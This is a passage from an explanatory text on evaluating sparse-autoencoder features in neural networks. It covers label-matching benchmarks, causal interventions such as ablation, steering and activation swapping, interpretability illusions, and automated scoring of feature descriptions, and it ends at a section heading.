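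Bau and colleagues also used the labels to test whether individual neurons match concepts better than arbitrary directions in activation space do. They took the 256 units of the last convolutional layer and rotated the activation space at random, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and a network that reversed it in the next step would produce the same outputs. But the rotated units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, which is some evidence for the unit claim. Because the rotated units still matched a fifth as many concepts, a single unit's match with a concept is weaker evidence than the total number of concepts matched.

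### Expert annotations of proteins

Protein language models learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein's sequence, much as text models learn to predict words. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders on each of the six layers of a small protein model, ESM-2-8M. Each autoencoder had 10,240 latents, compared with 320 neurons in the layer. The labels covered 433 concepts, such as binding sites and domains (sections of a protein with a characteristic structure or function), and came from Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of a large protein database.

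Ordinary recall works badly for such labels. One latent fires on two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain that Simon and Zou tested, and nowhere else. Because the domains are hundreds of amino acids long, the latent's recall is only 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the latent fired anywhere inside it, but still calculated precision for each amino acid. This raises the latent's recall and F1 to 1. The adjustment is reasonable, but the perfect score only shows that "tyrosine recombinase domain" identifies the proteins on which the latent fires. It doesn't explain why the latent fires on those two positions.

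Comparing 10,240 latents with 433 concepts at five firing thresholds gives about 22 million possible comparisons for each layer, and some will look good by chance. Simon and Zou guarded against this by selecting pairs with an F1 above 0.5 in 25,000 proteins and keeping only those that also passed in another 25,000. Up to 2,548 latents per layer passed, compared with at most 46 neurons. The latents covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons 15.

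Comparing 2,548 latents with 46 neurons exaggerates the difference, because there are 32 times as many latents as neurons. At best, about 25% of latents and 14% of neurons matched a concept. The number of concepts covered is better evidence that the autoencoder separated information that was mixed together in the neurons, though having more latents to choose from raises that number too. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders, no latent matched a complex biological concept, but hundreds matched individual types of amino acid. Matches with labels so directly present in the input are therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned.

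A label can also describe a latent wrongly even when its F1 is above 0.5. Three latents matched the label for the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, a family of bacterial proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to these receptors. The other two also fired on similar barrels in other proteins, so "beta barrel" would have described them better.

Some apparent errors were errors in the labels. One latent fires on a short pattern called a Nudix box, and all but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had the matching annotation in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, lists the pattern for the remaining protein, so Swiss-Prot had probably left it out. Consulting another database keeps the reference independent of the latent. If researchers corrected the labels only because a latent disagreed with them, the test would become circular.

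A low score may also be due to the network rather than the autoencoder. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a similar test to two ESM-2 models, using autoencoders with 20,480 latents for both. On the model with 3 billion parameters, latents matched 233 of 476 concepts. On the model with 8 million, they matched 95 with a TopK autoencoder and 72 with a Matryoshka one. The smaller model may not represent many of the missing concepts, in which case no autoencoder could find them.

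### Board positions that a program can calculate

Board games make it easier to tell these explanations apart, because a program can calculate every label exactly and researchers can check separately whether the network has the information. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one trained on 16 million chess games played by people and the other on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Both models receive only a list of moves, so they have to compute the board position from the moves. Earlier studies had found that linear probes could read the board position from the models' activations.

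Karvonen and colleagues defined a board property as a yes-or-no fact about the position, such as "there is a white knight on f3". There are 768 such facts in chess, for 12 types of piece on 64 squares, and 128 in Othello. Their coverage metric finds the best latent for each property and averages the results:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max F1(latent i at cut-off t, property g)

Here G is the set of properties, and the maximum runs over all latents and over cut-offs from 0 to 90% of a latent's highest activation. Coverage is 1 only if every property has a latent that detects it perfectly.

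The other metric, board reconstruction, can use several latents to identify one property. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find all the latents with a precision of at least 0.95 for each property. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its latents fired. They then calculated the F1 for each whole board and averaged over boards.

The difference matters when latents are narrow. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and on no other positions. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so the best F1 is 0.18. But together they detect the knight every time, so reconstruction is perfect for that property.

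The table gives the best scores for the piece and disc positions.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders kept most of the information about the board, but they usually did not give each fact its own latent. The probes show that the networks do represent these facts, so missing information in the networks can't explain a coverage of about 0.5, though it might explain a low score on a small protein model.

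A coverage of 0.5 is not necessarily a failure, because the network may itself combine pieces into larger patterns. Latents for those patterns would then be closer to the network's own units than latents for single pieces. High reconstruction can also have several explanations. For example, a latent that had only memorised a common chess opening would have high precision for every piece in that opening. Memorisation is less likely to explain the Othello result, because random games soon diverge.

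Karvonen and colleagues also found that the usual way to label a fact can differ from how the network represents it. Latents tended to track "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned", where "my" refers to the player whose turn it is. If the researchers had used colour labels on every turn, a perfect "my king" latent would have looked wrong whenever it was Black's move. An earlier study of Othello had found the same pattern, so they avoided this problem by using only activations from just before White's moves.

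Karvonen and colleagues also scored the autoencoders on strategic properties they chose from their knowledge of chess and from earlier research. A program can determine without error whether a piece is pinned, but the researchers had to choose to include pins among the properties. They list this dependence on researchers' choices as a limitation of their metrics.

### AxBench: texts written to order

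No program can calculate whether a paragraph is about regret, and paying people to label texts for thousands of concepts is expensive. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write texts with and without a given concept, and labeled each text according to the instruction the model was given.

The concepts came from autoencoders. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, publishes a short description of each latent, usually written by GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They tested detection and steering at each layer, making eight tasks.

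For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote positive examples by answering ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. The negative examples were the Gemma model's normal answers to other instructions. The test set also included hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense. For a baseball concept, a hard negative might mention a sales pitch. Each concept had 144 training texts, none of them hard negatives, and about 72 test texts.

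Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen positive text a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. To measure steering, they used each method to push the model towards the concept while it responded to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

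| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
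| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. This simple method beat the described latents on both tasks, and Wu and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders are not competitive.

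The two rows for autoencoder latents show how much the detection result depends on the descriptions. In one, Wu and colleagues used the latent that the description came from. In the other, they ignored the descriptions and chose the latent that best separated the positive and negative training texts. With the same autoencoders and test texts, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the gap between the autoencoders and the best methods therefore came from the link between a latent and its description, not from a lack of latents that could detect the concept.

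A wrong description can lower a latent's score. If Neuronpedia described the latent that fires on "inning" and "innings" as "baseball", GPT-4o-mini would write texts that mention pitchers and home runs, but perhaps neither of those words. The latent wouldn't fire and would score low, even though it detects the two words almost perfectly. A difference-in-means direction can't have this problem, because the labelled texts define it. AxBench is therefore a fair test of an autoencoder together with its published descriptions, but a poor test of whether its latents track anything.

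Even an accurate description could lower the score. Wu and colleagues say that Neuronpedia's descriptions are often about particular tokens rather than broader ideas, but they told GPT-4o-mini to avoid copying words from the description where possible. If a latent fires only on the word "however", and its description says so, a text written this way might leave out the one word that activates it. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results at least partly to the limits of automated descriptions.

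The higher score of 0.917 also calls for caution, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues included that classifier to measure how well a method could score using only statistical quirks in generated text. One such quirk may be the writer's style, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. A latent that responded to GPT-4o-mini's style would separate the two groups in training, and only the hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote, would show that it wasn't detecting the concept.

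Every method also scores higher on a balanced test set than it would on ordinary text, most of which does not contain a given concept. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, leaving about 1% positive, the F1 of the described latents on Gemma-2-2B fell from about 0.77 to 0.30, and the F1 of difference in means fell from about 0.92 to 0.75.

### Labels from users' tags

Choosing latents by labels greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They scored latents on how well they capture patterns in the input and on whether they have an understandable effect on the output, and few scored highly on both. Removing latents with little effect on the output made steering two to three times better. On the leaderboard for Stanford NLP's *AxBench*, these filtered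 latents average 0.51 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.17 for unfiltered ones on the same layers.

The filter may not work equally well on every model and layer. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares ways of choosing latents on one layer of the smaller Gemma-2-2B. A language model that considered both a latent's inputs and its effects on the output chose latents that steered 23% better than unfiltered ones, averaged over different levels of strictness. The same method did 31% better than the filter of Arad and colleagues, which implies that on this layer their filter was slightly worse than no filter.

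Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, published a partial rebuttal of AxBench in May 2026. They replaced the automated descriptions with labels from people. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen ran posts from 11 of the site's forums through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the share of tokens on which each latent fired. If the share passed a cut-off, they counted the latent as predicting the tag. They scored every pair of latent and tag with a calibrated F1:

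F1_c = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN), where c = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP, FP and FN count the true positives, false positives and false negatives, and π is the share of posts with the tag. Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is, so scores for rare and common tags are hard to compare. The factor c corrects for this by treating every tag as if it appeared on the same share of posts, π₀ = 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, c is about 10, so each false positive counts ten times.

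A heavy penalty on false positives can be reasonable even though users often leave out tags, because the cut-off can vary and the penalty pushes it upwards. A post about applying for a PhD might mention Europe without having a "Europe" tag, so a good Europe latent could appear to make a false positive. With a higher cut-off, the latent has to fire on much of the post, which a passing mention is unlikely to cause.

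Jørgensen and Hansen removed tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of tag and latent. For several forums, steering with these latents came close to AxBench's LoRA result but remained behind prompting. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed when only the concept rating was counted. As a check, they steered with 100 random latents, labeled with their Neuronpedia descriptions, and got scores largely consistent with those of Wu and colleagues.

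The rebuttal shows that some latents have labels that predict both when they fire and what they do. This is weaker evidence about autoencoders in general, because Wu and colleagues sampled descriptions from the whole list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. Tags are also easier targets than many automated descriptions. Prompting also improved with the tags, which suggests that part of the gain came from simpler concepts. AxBench also includes stronger baselines than LoRA, which scored about 0.59 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.77 for LoReFT and 1.07 for prompting.

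The output filter mattered less than expected. Steering was only modestly worse without it, so for these latents a good match with human labels was already a fair guide to their effect. In AxBench, by contrast, choosing latents by labels did not help. One possible reason for the difference is that the tags come from real posts on a wide range of topics, so a latent is less likely to match them through some quirk of generated text. Another is that Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted their settings to improve the concept ratings, though they held out one layer and four forums to check that the method still worked. They did not manage to steer another model, Llama-3.1-8B, well with its autoencoders.

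The steering scores also have errors, because a language model assigns them. Steering with the "spain" latent made the model write a comment in Spanish, and steering with "cavalry" made it write about a horse, but the judge gave both answers 0 for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering can confirm that a label is correct. A person might well have accepted these labels, or might have decided that "Spanish language" and "horses" were better.

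### What a match or a missing match shows

The choice between two correct sets of labels can decide which of two autoencoders looks better. Suppose one autoencoder has a separate latent for each of four equally common dog breeds, and the other has a single latent for all dogs. Against the label "dog", each breed latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. That would fail the cut-off of 0.5 that Simon and Zou used, while the dog latent would score 1. Against breed labels the result reverses, because the dog latent now has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1. Counting recall by domain, or letting several latents share a property as in board reconstruction, reduces the penalty for narrow latents but makes the test less able to identify units.

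Fewer than 20% of the latents that Simon and Zou found match a Swiss-Prot concept. The rest could be noise, artefacts of training or patterns that biologists have not named. One unmatched latent fires on a coiled structure with a repeating unit of six amino acids, which appears in proteins with various functions and has no Swiss-Prot annotation. Simon and Zou also had the language model Claude describe 1,200 latents and predict how strongly each would fire on new proteins. The accuracy of its predictions correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well a latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept. This suggests that many unmatched latents follow a pattern that someone could describe, though the evidence comes from a language model that also had access to the database's information about each protein.

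A latent's failure to match any label is therefore weak evidence against it. If a probe can read a concept from the same activations, as in the chess and Othello networks, and no latent matches that concept, this is stronger evidence against the autoencoder. Even then, the features the network uses may be broader or narrower than the labelled concepts.

A match supports the claim that the latent tracks something close to the label, if the test includes plausible alternatives and the latent was chosen on separate data. It does not show that the network uses what the latent tracks. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of machine learning in genetics, makes this point about attention weights, which control how much a protein model draws on one position when processing another. In some parts of a model, up to 63% of the strongest weights connect amino acids that are close together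 in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review concludes that the model has learned something related to protein structure, but that the correlation does not prove that its predictions rely on structure. Similarly, even perfect detection of a knight on f3 by a latent in a chess model would not prove that the model uses that information.

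## Does changing a feature change what the network does?

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the feature during a run and compare the output with that of an unaltered run.

### Ablation, steering and swapping

Most interventions on a latent add or subtract some amount of its decoder direction. Let x be the activation, dⱼ the direction of latent j, zⱼ the latent's value on the current input and zⱼ′ its value on a different input. The main interventions replace x with:

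ablation: x − zⱼdⱼ

steering: x + αdⱼ

swapping: x + (zⱼ′ − zⱼ)dⱼ

Ablation switches the latent off by setting it to zero. Zero may be an unusual value for a latent that is active most of the time, so some researchers set it to its average or to a random value instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists these variants. Steering pushes the activation along the direction with a strength α that the researcher chooses. Swapping, which many papers call patching or an interchange intervention, gives the latent the value it had on another input.

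If ablating a latent removes a behaviour, the latent is probably necessary for that behaviour. If steering along the latent's direction produces the behaviour, activity in that direction is probably sufficient for it, at least on the tested prompts. Swapping activations between runs can test either claim, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Putting an activation from a normal run into a run on a corrupted input tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting an activation from the corrupted run into the normal run tests whether the original activation is necessary for the behaviour.

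Corrupting a component and restoring it can lead to different conclusions about its role. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a neuron responds to the phrase "Nobel Peace" by combining signals from both words. Corrupting the neuron or either signal breaks the behaviour, so all three are necessary. But only the neuron is sufficient, because restoring one word's signal without the other has no effect.

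Ablation can also miss a feature that matters. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of chat models, mostly avoids ablation because removing one latent rarely changed even behaviour known to depend on it. This happened because the models it examines pick up the same information at several tokens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three latents that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the answers to placeholder text.

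Steering has the opposite weakness, since strong steering may produce an effect that the latent never has in ordinary use. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compare each latent with random directions of matching geometry. They also found latents whose descriptions fitted the texts that activated them but not the effects of steering them. For example, latents labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself made one model write in a contemplative voice and another write as "we". The effect of steering can also depend on the prompt, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites cases in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

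### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that uses swapping to test whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing others. It includes 3,552 cities, each listed with its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Huang and colleagues first look for the latents that carry a city's country. They train a linear classifier to predict the country from the latents and keep those with large weights. To test these latents, they replace their values for one city with those for another. For example, they run the network on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the latents' values at the end of the city's name. Then they run it on a prompt asking which country Paris is in, and replace the latents' values for Paris with those recorded for Tokyo. If the latents carry the country, the answer should change from France to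 Japan.

The same swap should not change other answers about Paris. The network should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French", and "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". Without this check, replacing the whole activation would look like a success, even though it turns every fact about Paris into a fact about Tokyo.

Huang and colleagues score the two requirements separately and then average them:

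Cause(A) = share of swaps that change attribute A to the source's value

Iso(A) = share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

If swapping the country latents changes the country 80% of the time and leaves the other attributes unchanged 60% of the time, the score is 0.7.

The average hides a good deal. For a network that answers every unaltered prompt correctly, a swap with no effect would get 0 for Cause and 1 for Iso, and a swap that replaced everything would get roughly the reverse. Both would score about 0.5. These are the results on Llama2-7B, as percentages, across RAVEL's five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations):

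| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions that produce the desired answer when swapped. The multi-task version also trains them to leave other attributes unchanged, so its training objective is nearly the same as the test. Its lead over the autoencoder's latents shows that the activations contain directions that separate the attributes better, but the autoencoder was trained without labels, so its objective did not reward finding them. The autoencoder is also at a disadvantage because its swaps pass through an imperfect reconstruction, whose error can change the answer.

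A low Iso score can also reflect how the network itself is organised. Ideally, the swap would change Paris's country to Japan but leave its continent as Europe and its language as French. If the network works out a city's language from its country, changing even a perfect country latent would also change the language. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate with any of five supervised methods, while language and continent were separable. Because the methods have different training objectives, their shared difficulty with country and language is more likely to come from the network than from the methods.

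### When the output needs a judge

In RAVEL, a program can compare the network's answer after a change with a known fact, so the score doesn't depend on a second model's judgment. For the claim that the network uses a feature, this is ground truth in the sense set out earlier, although city labels helped determine which latents to change.

Steering experiments often produce paragraphs instead of single words, so a judge has to decide whether a paragraph is "about regret". In AxBench the judge was a language model. Such an experiment shows that steering changed the network's output, but the claim that the change matches the concept depends on the judge. The need to judge the text can also affect the intervention. *Many Are My Names* sets steering strength by a latent's highest activation, a convention chosen partly to keep the text readable enough to judge. Researchers can avoid the judge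 by measuring how the probabilities of particular words change, provided they choose the words in advance.

### Supervised dictionaries as a standard

RAVEL does not show how well an autoencoder could do on a given task. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) provided a standard for a single task by building a set of features by hand.

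The task is indirect object identification. GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced the parts of the network that do this. Their account led Makelov and colleagues to describe each prompt by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute they computed a vector

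u(value) = average activation on prompts with that value − average activation on all prompts

and rebuilt an activation as the overall average plus three such vectors. To change Mary to Anna, they subtract the Mary vector and add the Anna vector.

The test compared the network's output after the edit with its output when given the real activation from a prompt about Anna. The predicted next word matched more than 80% of the time at every stage of the circuit tested. For the repeated name, this result is less impressive because leaving the activation unedited often produced nearly as much agreement.

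This dictionary can serve as a standard only if the attributes cover everything in the prompt that affects the answer, the network represents them at the places under test, and each value contributes a roughly fixed vector whatever the other values are. The successful edits support all three conditions, but they show only that the dictionary is a good decomposition. Another might work equally well, so an autoencoder could look worse merely because it divides the same information differently.

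Makelov and colleagues reduce this problem by also testing whether latents can control the network, regardless of what they mean. For each prompt, they search for up to k latents to remove or add so that the activation comes as close as possible to the one from the altered prompt. Autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts could change the order of the names with up to six latents, but had little success changing the names themselves. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more latents, and controlled the network no better than autoencoders trained on the task with decoder directions frozen at random values. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders thoroughly, so better-tuned ones might have performed better.

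The standard also exposed an error that would otherwise have been hard to see. In one attention head, both names affect the answer about equally, but the autoencoders learned latents for the non-repeated names and hardly any for the repeated ones. The vectors for the non-repeated names were slightly longer. When Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the autoencoders began to learn latents for the repeated names. They had apparently missed these names before because their vectors were shorter.

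### Descriptions that predict firing but not effects

In 2023, OpenAI researchers published descriptions that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how closely GPT-4's predictions from it matched the neuron's real activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sampled 300 descriptions from the top-scoring 0.6%, all with a correlation of at least 0.8.

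On new sentences, these descriptions did much worse. Neurons fired on 64% of the sentences that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the sentences they fired on fitted the descriptions, giving an F1 of 0.56. The original score used ten excerpts per neuron, half of them chosen because they activated it strongly. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "2000 and 2001", ten excerpts will rarely include a "2001" that would show the mistake.

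Huang and colleagues then tested the neurons by swapping their values between prompts. For a description such as "years", they ran GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2023 is" but gave the neurons the values they have on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should become 2001. Other tasks involved converting units, changing verb tense and naming capitals. For each concept, they swapped the values of more and more neurons, starting with those whose descriptions scored highest.

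On most tasks, neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though number neurons had somewhat more. Swapping every neuron in the chosen layers did change the answers, so those layers were relevant to the tasks. Neurons whose firing best matched the relevant words in the test inputs had much larger effects than those chosen by description. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% accounted for 80% of the effect. A neuron's activity therefore did help to predict whether the network used it when the researchers measured that activity directly on the task.

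Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. The descriptions may still be right about what activates the neurons, since the network may spread information about a year over hundreds of neurons, each with a small influence. But using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit would have worked about as well as choosing them at random.

### Matching directions that never fire

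Ablating a latent can also have no effect because the latent was not active. Bal (2026) examined this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions. The network represented only 22 of them, and Bal could read their directions from its weights. Bal trained one good autoencoder and one deliberately poor one, then matched each feature to the latent with the nearest decoder direction. Each matched latent was ablated while only its feature was present.

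In the poor autoencoder, 17 of the 22 ablations had no effect because the latent did not fire on any of 500 samples containing the feature. The paper's abstract wrongly reports this as up to 77% of features that passed a standard recovery test (a cosine of at least 0.90). The 17 include matches that failed the test, and Bal identifies only one that passed, with a cosine of 0.92. In a rerun with tighter control of randomness, 18 features passed, and ablating 3 of them (17%) had no effect. In the good autoencoder, 2 of the 22 ablations (9%) had no effect, and both matches had cosines above 0.999.

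A recovery test based on cosine similarity compares only decoder directions, but the encoder determines when a latent fires. A latent can therefore match a feature in the test without firing when that feature is present. In a TopK autoencoder, for example, a latent with a suitable decoder direction may repeatedly stay inactive because others respond more strongly.

Another cause is a pair of features that point in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A network can store two features this way if they rarely occur together. Suppose a latent's encoder and decoder weights both point along (1, 0). The latent fires on the first feature, where its encoder computes 1, but not on the second, where the encoder computes −1 and ReLU turns that into zero. Bal's recovery test ignores the sign of the cosine, so it still counts the latent as a perfect match for both features.

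All five inert matches in the rerun were of this kind. A test that took the sign into account would have rejected them, so they are evidence against using absolute cosine more than against recovery tests in general. Steering backwards along the latent's direction still produced the missing feature, with little effect on the others. Such a latent could therefore help control a network but not monitor it, because it doesn't activate when the feature appears.

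Bal's percentages are weak evidence about larger models because they come from one training run per autoencoder, with 22 features presented one at a time. They are unstable even in the toy setting: the poor autoencoder recovered about 11% of the features on average in the original runs and 82% in the rerun. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. Only 7 passed a looser cut-off of 0.5, and 1 of the 7 was inert, which is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to nearly 60%. The general lesson applies to larger models better than the rates do, because their autoencoders also have separate encoders and decoders. Checking whether a latent fires when its feature is present takes little compute and needs no intervention.

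### Can an intervention create the effect it finds?

A successful intervention can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. An input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The signal reaches the output through h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every real input but would affect the output if something activated it. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 but replace the value along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ with its value from x = 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, even though h₃ hasn't changed. The replacement changed the output by carrying the difference in h₁ between the two inputs into h₂.

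Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They used DAS to look for a direction carrying the order of the names in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant. Swapping the layer's activation along this direction reduced the network's log-odds for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Swapping the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened the network's preference for the right name. A direction they found in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) behaved as a genuine one should. Its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5% under the same test.

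In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the inventors of DAS, reject the word "illusion" and argue that good directions would fail the test too. They apply the test to h₃ itself in the three-unit network. Removing the part of this direction that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

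That calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction using a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to that length makes the output 5 again. It also restores the full effect of the diagonal direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. This supports the reply's doubts about the test, though for a different reason.

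Wu and colleagues also point out that the swap in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a network often contribute to the same task, so a part that moves the odds almost halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Neither point accounts for the comparison with the whole layer. If the layer normally supplied the order of the names, swapping all of it should have had at least some effect in the expected direction. The layer may contain two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be true of so many layers.

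The concern applies beyond DAS. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions, and even plain autoencoder reconstructions, move activations away from those the network normally produces. Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but not if it activates a pathway that real inputs don't. Which pathway is active matters for explaining the model's normal behaviour, but may not matter if the goal is only to steer the model.

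Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often interventions succeed through pathways a model doesn't normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. These stayed inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. In one version, the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range when active. When distributed alignment search (DAS) was trained on a model with these pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on a pronoun task came mainly through them. Distance from normal activations didn't help identify these successes, because on that task they tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones.

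In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions appeared to depend on abnormal activity in later layers. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, at about 30% in one setting where DAS could not use the directions carrying the genuine signal. These figures could be too low, because the check detects individual neurons outside their usual range and often misses pathways in which individually normal values combine abnormally.

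Autoencoder latents should be less prone to this problem than DAS directions, because they aren't trained to change the output. But a researcher who searches thousands of latents for the few that steer best is also selecting for effects, regardless of which pathway produces them.

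## How does one language model grade another's account of a feature?

An autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for people to describe and test one by one, so researchers leave much of this work to language models. An explainer writes a description of each latent, and a scorer uses the description to predict where the latent is active. The automated interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the latent's real activity, and researchers often compare autoencoders by their average scores.

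### From activating texts to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure and applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues later found that the resulting GPT-4 descriptions were often wrong and of little use for predicting the neurons' effects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the procedure to autoencoder latents.

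Paulo and colleagues ran language models on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. They then gave 40 excerpts that activated a latent to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B. Each excerpt was 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. They gave the scorer the explainer's description and a different set of excerpts, and asked it to predict the latent's activity in them.

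The description depends on which excerpts the explainer is given. For one latent, the excerpts with the strongest activations led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the whole range of activations led to a broader description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader description predicted the latent's firing with an accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one. For another latent, the strongest excerpts worked better. They led to a clear description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague one about articles and prepositions, which scored 0.54.

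Bills and colleagues scored descriptions by simulation. The scorer predicts how strongly the neuron fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, pᵢ is the prediction, ā and p̄ are their averages, and the sums run over every token in the test texts. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly.

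### Detection and fuzzing

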